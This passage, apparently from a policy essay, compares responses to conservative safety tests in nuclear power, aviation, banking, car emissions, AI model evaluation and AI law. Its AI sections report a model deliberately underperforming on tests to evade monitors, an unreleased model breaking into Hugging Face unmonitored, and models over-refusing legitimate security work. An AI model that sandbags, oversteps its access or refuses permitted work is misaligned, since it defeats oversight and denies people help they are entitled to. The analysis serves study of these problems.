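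A plant that had given up the margin and kept an allowance of only 0.5 per cent would have run about 2 per cent above the power it had analysed if its meter had been wrong by 2.5 per cent. Fort Calhoun, a plant in Nebraska, nearly took that risk. The NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* records that the plant got permission in January 2004 for a 1.6 per cent power increase based on one of these meters. Westinghouse then warned the plant's owner that the meter might be inaccurate, and the NRC restored the old limit in May, before the plant had used the higher one.

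Over-conservatism did cause the original problem here, and the operators responded by contesting the rule. They succeeded because researchers could test the pessimistic assumptions and the regulator was willing to change them. Changing the models took 14 years, and changing the power margin took 26. The NRC is still moving in that direction. In July 2026 it proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules, which Power Magazine reports includes risk-based alternatives to many long-standing prescriptive requirements.

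### Small aircraft and the cost of approval

At Byron, a margin that looked excessive gave some protection. Strict approval rules for small aircraft may have made flying more dangerous, because they kept out a device meant to prevent crashes.

A wing *stalls*, losing much of its lift, when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Pilots of small aircraft usually judge how close they are to a stall from their airspeed, which is an indirect guide. An aeroplane that stalls at 50 knots in level flight will stall at about 71 knots in a level turn banked at 60 degrees, although the wing stalls at about the same angle in both cases. An angle-of-attack indicator shows the pilot the wing's current angle to the oncoming air. Military and large civil aircraft have long had these indicators, but few small aircraft did.

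Before 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treated an added indicator much like other certified equipment. The manufacturer had to get the design and production approved, and installing the device in each type of aircraft also required approval. These rules exist because a faulty instrument can mislead a pilot, but they are expensive for a product with few buyers. If approval costs $500,000, for example, it adds $10 to the price of each device when the manufacturer sells 50,000 and $1,000 when it sells 500. Amateur builders, whose aircraft don't need the same certification, could already buy cheaper indicators.

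In the gate model's terms, many manufacturers withdrew. The cost of showing that an indicator was safe kept them from applying, so the FAA rarely had to reject a safe one.

In February 2014 the FAA acknowledged that the effort and cost of approval had limited the use of these indicators, and introduced a simpler procedure. A manufacturer could certify in a letter that its device met an industry standard, as long as the device only supplemented the required instruments. In 2016 the FAA extended this approach to other safety equipment that aircraft don't have to carry.

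The FAA also rewrote Part 23, its design rules for small aeroplanes, after Congress ordered it to in 2013. An advisory committee had set the goal of doubling safety while halving the cost of certification. The new version, which took effect in August 2017, replaced many detailed design requirements with statements of what an aeroplane must be able to do. Manufacturers can show compliance by following industry standards the FAA has accepted.

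Several manufacturers brought out indicators under the 2014 policy, but evidence that this reduced accidents is weak. Accident rates also depend on training, weather and the type of flying, and owners who pay for an optional safety device may be more careful than those who don't. The new Part 23 will take even longer to show an effect, because it mainly concerns new designs and the average small aeroplane in the United States is several decades old. The case shows that approval costs kept a promising device out of many cockpits, but not how many people died as a result.

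The FAA limited the risk of its simpler procedure by restricting what the devices could do. An indicator that only informs the pilot is less dangerous when it fails than a system that controls the aircraft. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false angle-of-attack readings. A regulator can reasonably ask for much less evidence about an extra warning than about software that can do this.

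### Banks that overstated their risk

Aircraft equipment makers could avoid an expensive check by not applying, but large banks have to report their trading risk. Under rules introduced in the late 1990s, they could calculate it with their own models. A bank reported its *value-at-risk*, an amount that its trading losses should exceed on only 1 per cent of days. It had to hold capital (money from its owners that can absorb losses) in proportion to that figure.

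A bank that understated its risk would have to hold less capital, so the rules included a test. Supervisors counted *exceedances*, the days in the past 250 on which the bank had lost more than its reported value-at-risk. The more exceedances there were, the higher the multiplier applied to the bank's average value-at-risk to calculate its required capital. The last column of the table gives the chance of each result for a bank whose figures are exactly right, assuming one day's result doesn't affect the next.

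| Exceedances in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance for an accurate bank (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | 89.2 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 3.50 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 3.85 | 0.1 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | under 0.1 |

A bank that estimated its risk accurately therefore had about an 11 per cent chance of being penalised on a false alarm. A bank that overstated its risk faced no penalty beyond the extra capital that the higher figure required.

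Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, compared the reported figures of Canada's six largest commercial banks with their daily trading results. Over 7,354 trading days, accurate figures should have produced about 74 exceedances. There were two. They estimated that the banks had overstated their risk by between 19 and 79 per cent. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002) had also found conservative figures at large US banks in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*

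Avoiding the penalty would have been a poor reason for the banks to pad their figures, because padding raises the capital they need by more than it saves. By the table, an accurate bank can expect an average multiplier of about 3.05, so if its true value-at-risk is 100, it needs capital of about 305 on average. If it reports 120 instead, it will almost never be penalised, but it needs 360. Padding by 79 per cent requires more extra capital than even the maximum penalty.

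Banks may have had other reasons to fear exceedances. Supervisors could question a model that produced too many, or stop the bank from using it, and a published exceedance is embarrassing. Padding its risk estimates also costs a bank little if it already holds more capital than it needs. Pérignon, Deng and Wang gave extreme caution as one explanation for the padding.

They also suggested an explanation that involves no strategy. A bank's losses in shares and in currencies, for example, rarely peak on the same day, so its total risk is less than the sum of the separate risks. A bank that underestimates this effect overstates its total risk. But Pérignon and Smith (2010) tested this idea on US banks in *Diversification and Value-at-Risk* and found no sign that the banks underestimated the effect.

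The trading results may also have been misleading. Value-at-risk estimates what a bank could lose on the investments it already holds, but many banks compared it with daily results that included fees and profits from trading during the day. Suppose a bank with a value-at-risk of 10 million loses 12 million on its investments and earns 3 million in fees. Its recorded loss is 9 million, so the exceedance disappears. *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* (Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, 2011) found that most banks tested their models on such data. Some of the missing exceedances may therefore come from a flawed test rather than padding.

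Whatever its cause, the banks' apparent caution didn't last through the financial crisis. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis*, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2014) found that large banks' VaR figures were highly conservative before the crisis. During it, losses exceeded these figures too often, and often in quick succession, because the banks' models adjusted too slowly.

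Some banks also understated their risk when they had most to gain from doing so. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that losses exceeded a bank's reported risk figure more often after its own capital had fallen. Such a bank has more reason to report a low figure because it has more difficulty providing the required capital.

Regulators responded to the crisis by making banks also calculate their risk as if markets were under severe stress. Later rules replaced value-at-risk in the capital calculation with the average size of the worst losses, and excluded fees from the trading results used to test the models. None of these changes was mainly a response to padding. The Canadian evidence is consistent with the idea that a one-sided penalty leads firms to exaggerate, but ordinary caution or poor data could also explain it.

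### Car makers and the laboratory test

A car maker needs approval before it can sell a new model, and for many years European regulators based their decision on emissions measured in a laboratory. The car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, with gentle acceleration and an average of about 34 kilometres an hour. The fixed pattern made results comparable, but manufacturers also knew exactly what the test would involve. Unlike Appendix K, the test had no hidden safety margin. If anything it was too lenient, because cars usually pollute more on real roads.

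Volkswagen gamed the American version of such a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing a *defeat device*, software that detected the test from signs like the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but reduced their effect on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Volkswagen later said about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

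False rejections can't explain this, because the cars exceeded the limit in use. It was also possible to meet the limit. Researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and published the results in 2014. On most routes, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 generally stayed within it.

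The limit was strict, though, and meeting it in everyday driving was expensive and inconvenient. In the gate model, Volkswagen faced almost no false rejections (a near 0), a high cost of making a compliant car (a large c) and a trick that nearly always worked (g near 1). Under those conditions, a developer who cares only about money will cheat, however accurate the test is for honest applicants.

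Car makers also gamed the European test by legal means. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that had commissioned the American road tests, compared official carbon dioxide figures with drivers' records of fuel use. On average, cars sold in 2001 emitted less than 10 per cent more on the road than in the laboratory. By 2015 the gap was about 40 per cent. The test's pattern of speeds had hardly changed, so an unrealistic test can't by itself explain the growth. Limits and taxes based on the official figures had become stricter, and manufacturers had learned to use the tolerances in the test procedure, such as by making test cars roll more easily than ordinary ones.

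European regulators made the test harder to recognise and prepare for. From September 2017, new models had to pass a more realistic laboratory test and a drive on public roads with portable measuring equipment, on a route not fixed in advance. Because road measurements are less precise, the rules allowed for error. The limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre, but on the road a car could at first emit 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams. The allowance later fell to 1.5 times the limit, or 120 milligrams.

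Appendix K also allowed for measurement error, but it did so by requiring nuclear operators to assume that their reactors were running at higher power than the instruments showed. The European rule instead let car makers assume that their cars were cleaner than the equipment showed. This protected manufacturers from false rejections by letting some cars exceed the limit. Even so, diesel cars approved under the road test have generally emitted far less nitrogen oxide in everyday driving than earlier models.

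## How AI developers have responded to safety tests and testing laws

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, mostly under policies they wrote themselves. A model passes some of these tests only if there is good evidence that it lacks the ability, so a harmless model can fail. Developers have usually responded to a failure by adding safeguards and releasing the model anyway. They have also rewritten the policies several times. They have responded differently to testing laws in New York and the European Union, because both let companies judge for themselves whether the law covers their product.

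### How a rule-out test works

A *rule-out test* begins with a *capability threshold*, a description of an ability that would make a model dangerous to release with ordinary safeguards. In 2025, one threshold used by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

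Nobody can directly test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, since that would mean letting people build one. Testers use substitutes, such as exam questions, planning exercises and trials in which novices work with and without the model. If the results are low enough, the company concludes that the model is below the threshold. Otherwise the company can't rule the ability out, so it treats the model as having it.

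Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it triples novices' chance of completing a task, and runs a trial with ten people in each group. Two succeed without the model and four with it. The model seems to double their chances, but with so few people the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to more than 8. The company can't rule out tripling, so the model fails. If each group had 500 people and the same shares succeeded, the interval would run from about 1.6 to 2.5 and the model would pass. A model below the danger threshold can therefore fail just because the trial was too small, much as a safe program can fail because a verifier ran out of time.

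Unlike a sound verifier, a rule-out test can also pass a dangerous model. Testers may not get the model to show what it can do. In an October 2024 review of its first year of testing, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A model might also hide an ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed its model GPT-6 Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught.

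### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), although it wasn't sure the model needed them. The protections include tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block help with weapons. Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on some weapons tests. In one trial, people asked to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon scored 63 per cent on average with Opus 4 and 25 per cent without it. Anthropic judged this result too close to its level of concern to rule out the danger.

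Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, and that it could lower the protections if further tests cleared the model. Anthropic acted early partly to try out and improve the protections before it had to rely on them.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company treated the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, despite having no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, the agent got four of ten questions right on one biology test, compared with an average of 1.5 for an earlier model,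 o3.

*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution other developers should take. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, was less impressed, and in *ChatGPT Agent* (2025) called OpenAI's "High" security standard so vague that nobody outside the company could prove OpenAI had failed to meet it.

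Either decision may have been a false rejection. Nobody has established whether these models could have helped a novice make a weapon, and the companies had little reason to find out, because failing the test had fairly minor consequences. Both released the product on schedule with more protection. A company that could not release its model without a clean result would have had a much stronger motive to dispute or weaken the test.

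### When the suspicion was right

Failing a safety test began to have more serious consequences in August 2026, when OpenAI was testing Astra before its release. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

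Further tests confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of an operating system. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model with stronger safeguards.

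In this case the precaution wasn't a false rejection, but it delayed training and required more computing. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after another of its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until late August. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

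According to Constantin, OpenAI had underestimated the capabilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face, so nobody was monitoring it.

### How the companies rewrote their policies

In 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still states that commitment but makes it slightly easier to meet. It removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously, the policy had left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. It took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was thus able to change its standard about a week before having to meet it, while an eBPF programmer can't change the kernel's verifier at all.

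The tests were also becoming harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for models that can automate AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting more difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work, which its policy required only for models that had crossed the threshold.

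Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 relies on published safety goals and on *Risk Reports*, which estimate the danger from all the company's deployed models. In explaining the change, Anthropic said the evidence on biological risk was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies produced results only after newer models were out.

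Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave two further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026): some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and many people had understood the old policy as a promise to stop even if competitors carried on.

Critics disagreed about whether this was an improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. It added that whether the change does good overall would depend on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks.

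Anthropic's reasons combine two objections to requiring models to pass a safety test. One is that the test may no longer be able to clear a safe model, in which case the developer faces false rejections and needs a better test. The other is that stopping would let competitors get ahead, which would be a problem even if the test were perfectly accurate. When a company weakens its promise for both reasons at once, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

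Anthropic has kept revising the new policy. Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold for AI research meant doubling the speed of AI progress, not merely doubling researchers' productivity. It also stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 gave the trust that oversees the company a say in choosing outside reviewers, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and has separate parts for the company's recommendations to the industry and for external review of its Risk Reports. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2.

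OpenAI has moved its checks earlier. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development as well for models with Critical capability. Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the company hadn't yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability. This gap mattered once Astra reached the Critical threshold. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind the framework in July, which the company disputes.

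By late September OpenAI wanted to require structured safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run could continue. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it is still working towards a full *safety case*, an organised argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable. It doubts that such arguments can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI also has a document that matches its practices to Californian and European legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

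### Filters that block harmless requests

When a model fails a rule-out test, the safeguards added in response pass some of the false alarms on to its users. One common safeguard is a *classifier*, a smaller model that reads requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. It sometimes blocks harmless requests.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. An early form withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The revised form cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and needed about 24 per cent more computing power. In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers described a successor that refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests.

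Such averages can look excellent even when the filter often refuses some users. Suppose that 50 of those 10,000 requests come from biologists asking about viruses, and that all five refusals fall on them. The filter then blocks one in ten of their requests and no one else's. This is probably why biologists and security researchers have complained much more than the average rates would suggest.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured the problem for security work, using 2,390 real requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks. Language models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning that avoided such words. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests for help in closing a system's weak points and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software. Users who explained that they had permission were refused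 more often. These refusals came from the models' own training, so a better external filter wouldn't remove them.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks were increasing.

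Astra's monitors can also interrupt work unrelated to security, especially when the model runs for a long time on its own. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the paused action and continue. When software calls the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessor, but its launch posts do not include a false-alarm rate for the new monitors. Without that rate, it is hard to judge whether complaints about the monitors reflect a common problem or the experience of a few users.

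Some blocked users move to another model, most clearly when the company arranges the switch. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it let people continue a blocked conversation with the older and less capable Sonnet 4. It also reported that false alarms had fallen to a tenth of the rate it first described, and had halved since May. In February 2026, OpenAI began sending suspicious-looking requests for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, which annoyed developers whose work was harmless.

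The number of people who leave for a competitor is harder to establish, because the companies don't publish figures and forum accounts are anecdotal. These departures could improve or reduce safety. If a network defender moves to a model with weaker safeguards, the defensive work still gets done, but the first developer loses a customer and the chance to learn from the false alarm.

### Verified access

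Both companies let some people use a less restricted service once they verify their identity, to reduce false refusals without weakening the filter for everyone. By October 2024, Anthropic was planning such a system, in which it would check whether a partner was trustworthy and the intended use was beneficial. In 2026 it opened a verification programme for security professionals whose legitimate work its filters might block.

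OpenAI introduced special access for life scientists with GPT-5 in August 2025, and a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It was more cautious with Astra, giving the advanced security functions to a small group of testers first. It planned to extend access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

These schemes are a clear response to false rejection, because they restore an ability to people who can use it safely. Like Rust's `unsafe` blocks or an appeal against a rejected product, they depend on whether reviewers can tell safe cases from unsafe ones. An identity check doesn't show what somebody intends to do, and it favours people with an employer who can vouch for them. A student or an independent researcher may do equally useful work but have no easy way to prove it.

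The companies could make the schemes easier to evaluate by publishing how many people apply, how many they reject and how long a decision takes. A low rate of false refusals among approved users would mean little if most legitimate applicants never got approval.

### Keeping models inside the company

A developer whose model can't pass a release test can keep using it internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, for Axios) reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep their most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A company could also sell science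 or business products that rely on such a model without giving customers direct access to it.

If those accounts are accurate, the staff believe that the models are dangerous and that a rejection would be correct, so they aren't responding to false rejections.

OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson addressed the idea directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models.

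An adequate response to a failed safety test depends on where the danger comes from. OpenAI's plan for Astra distinguishes misuse by malicious people from harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. Restricting a model to internal use prevents most misuse, because outsiders can't reach it, but does much less to prevent unauthorised actions. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and being tested at the time. OpenAI now requires its Astra-class models to pass an alignment test for unauthorised actions before anyone in the company can use them.

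In an essay on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited internal use of one model while it improved monitoring. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Anthropic's share price rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

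In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the law should slow internal use too. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. Amodei rejects a complete halt because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

For lawmakers, the main problem with a test that applies only at release is that it gives companies a reason to use models internally instead of releasing them. A company can still use a powerful unreleased model for research or programming, but outside researchers can't examine it. This incentive exists even if the test never makes a mistake, and it is stronger if the test rejects safe models.

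### New York's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has required tests of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an *automated employment decision tool*, such as software that scores job applicants, must have an independent auditor check it for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

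The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under this law, an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it posts the result.

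For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, the tool's score must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a human conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether this describes its hiring. Someone looking at an employer's website can't tell whether it has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*.

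The law's vague scope also makes it hard to learn anything from the good ratios. Employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, so the published audits may be mostly favourable.

Since the audit can't stop anyone from using a tool, false rejection explains little of the missing paperwork, though false alarms might play a small part. Suppose a fair tool has an even chance of selecting each of 20 men and 20 women. By chance alone, the lower selection rate will be less than 0.8 times the higher one about 46 per cent of the time. With 1,000 of each, this almost never happens. A small employer could therefore have to publish an alarming figure about a fair tool, which might lead to a lawsuit. That would give it a reason to stay quiet, but an employer with a biased tool would also have a reason to do so.

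Weak enforcement gave employers another reason not to worry. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years, and 75 per cent of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The $500 fine for a first violation is also small for a large employer, although fines can add up daily. In the gate model's terms, g was close to 1 for an employer that did nothing.

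### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery or lifts. The developer has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, arrange human oversight and confirm that the system meets the requirements before selling it. For most of the listed uses, the developer makes this last check itself, so there is usually no outside verifier that could wrongly reject a safe system.

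The developer can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk. The Act exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. Software that copies applicants' qualifications into a standard form could qualify, but the exemption excludes any system that profiles people, such as software that ranks applicants by evaluating their personal characteristics.

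A developer that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the database requirement, but the Parliament and the member states kept it. The database makes the exemption easier to check than New York's, because officials can at least see who has claimed it.

Many developers can't easily tell whether their systems count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 business systems under the draft Act. It found that 18 per cent were high-risk and 42 per cent were not, but it couldn't classify the other 40 per cent. The final text is clearer in places, so the unclear share may be lower now. A developer who is unsure may remove a useful function, or describe the system as less important than it is, before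 any check has rejected the system.

European industry has mostly objected to the timetable. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. The technical standards for compliance were also late. In 2026 lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now begin on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, for the uses listed in the law, and on August 2, 2028, instead of August 2027, for AI in regulated products.

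Companies have also withheld AI products from the EU, and critics of the Act sometimes cite these as its effects. The reasons the companies or regulators gave at the time point mostly to other laws:

| Product | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Google postponed the EU launch from June to July 2023 | The Irish privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Meta AI | Meta called off a launch in June 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025 | The Irish regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts |
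| Apple Intelligence | Apple held it back on EU iPhones until April 2025 | Competition rules on opening its systems to rivals |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta's licence from September 2024 excluded companies based in the EU | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment, with privacy law the main concern |

None of the four cases was a response to a false rejection under the AI Act, because the Act's high-risk checks hadn't begun. Three ended with a European launch, so users mainly faced a delay. Uncertain rules can keep a product off the market as effectively as a failed test, and making the test more accurate wouldn't solve that problem.

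The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, even though it rejected this way of showing that it does.

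A newer dispute is about the tests companies run internally. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

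There are arguments against the lawyers' broader reading of the exemption. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though it isn't clear whether an agent that escapes its isolated environment counts as such testing. Under the Commission's guidance, a developer's duties for the most capable models also start with the main training run, well before release. If the broader reading prevails, a developer could keep a model outside much of the Act by continuing to test it and never putting it on the market.

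## Requiring proof that an AI system is safe

No law that AI developers have faced so far requires a mathematical proof that a system is safe, but some researchers want such proofs for the most dangerous systems. Developers could then run such a system only if a verifier accepted it, so the verifier's false rejections would matter far more than a bug-finder's.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people can be sure of controlling very capable AI only if they build it to provably meet their requirements. The AI could write a program and a proof that the program meets the requirements, and a small proof checker would confirm the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI itself.

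David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Besides a specification and a verifier, it has a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier has to show that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding similar work in 2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme.

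For an ordinary program, the rules of the programming language serve as the world model, and they are exact. But a machine that moves through a building needs a model of floors, brakes and people, which nobody can describe exactly.

Take a warehouse cart whose neural network sets the speed according to the distance to the nearest obstacle. The specification requires that the cart can always stop in time. If the cart moves at v metres per second and its brakes take b metres per second off its speed every second, it needs this many metres to stop:

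v² / 2b

Suppose the cart is driving at 2.2 metres per second when an obstacle is 1 metre away. On this warehouse's floor, its braking deceleration b is 3 metres per second squared, so it stops in 0.81 metres. But the world model also has to cover other floors, so it allows for b as low as 2, at which the cart would need 1.21 metres to stop. The verifier therefore rejects the cart, even though it would be safe in the warehouse where its owner wants to use it.

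The specification can also cause a false rejection in practice, for example if it treats the plastic curtain as an obstacle when the cart is meant to push through it. Even if both are right, the verifier may be too imprecise to find the proof.

### The case for rejecting many safe systems

The best argument for a strict proof requirement is that approving an unsafe system might kill thousands of people, which nobody can undo. If the verifier rejects a safe system, its developer can look for a better proof and try again, so the error often causes only a delay.

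Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a safe system brings a benefit of 1, an unsafe one does harm of 10,000, and 1 system in 100 is unsafe. A regulator can use a test that catches 99 per cent of unsafe systems and rejects 10 per cent of safe ones, or a sound verifier that rejects 90 per cent of safe ones. The average result per submitted system is:

Test: 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = −0.109

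Verifier: 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099

The verifier is better even though it rejects nine out of ten safe systems. But if an unsafe system did harm of 1,000, the test would be clearly better, scoring 0.791. The two are equal at a harm of about 7,900, so people who disagree about requiring proof may disagree about how bad a failure could be.

This calculation assumes that rejected systems stay out of use. If developers run them internally or in another country, the verifier prevents less harm. The calculation also treats the share of unsafe systems as fixed, but that share may depend on whether developers have a reason to build safe ones. Under the reward-for-safety condition, if a verifier rejects 90 per cent of safe systems, a developer has a reason to build a safe one only if approval is worth more than ten times the extra cost of safety.

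Supporters expect far fewer false rejections than that, because developers can design their systems to be provable. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect verifier for all programs, but a developer needs a proof for only one program. Airbus's flight software is a good example.

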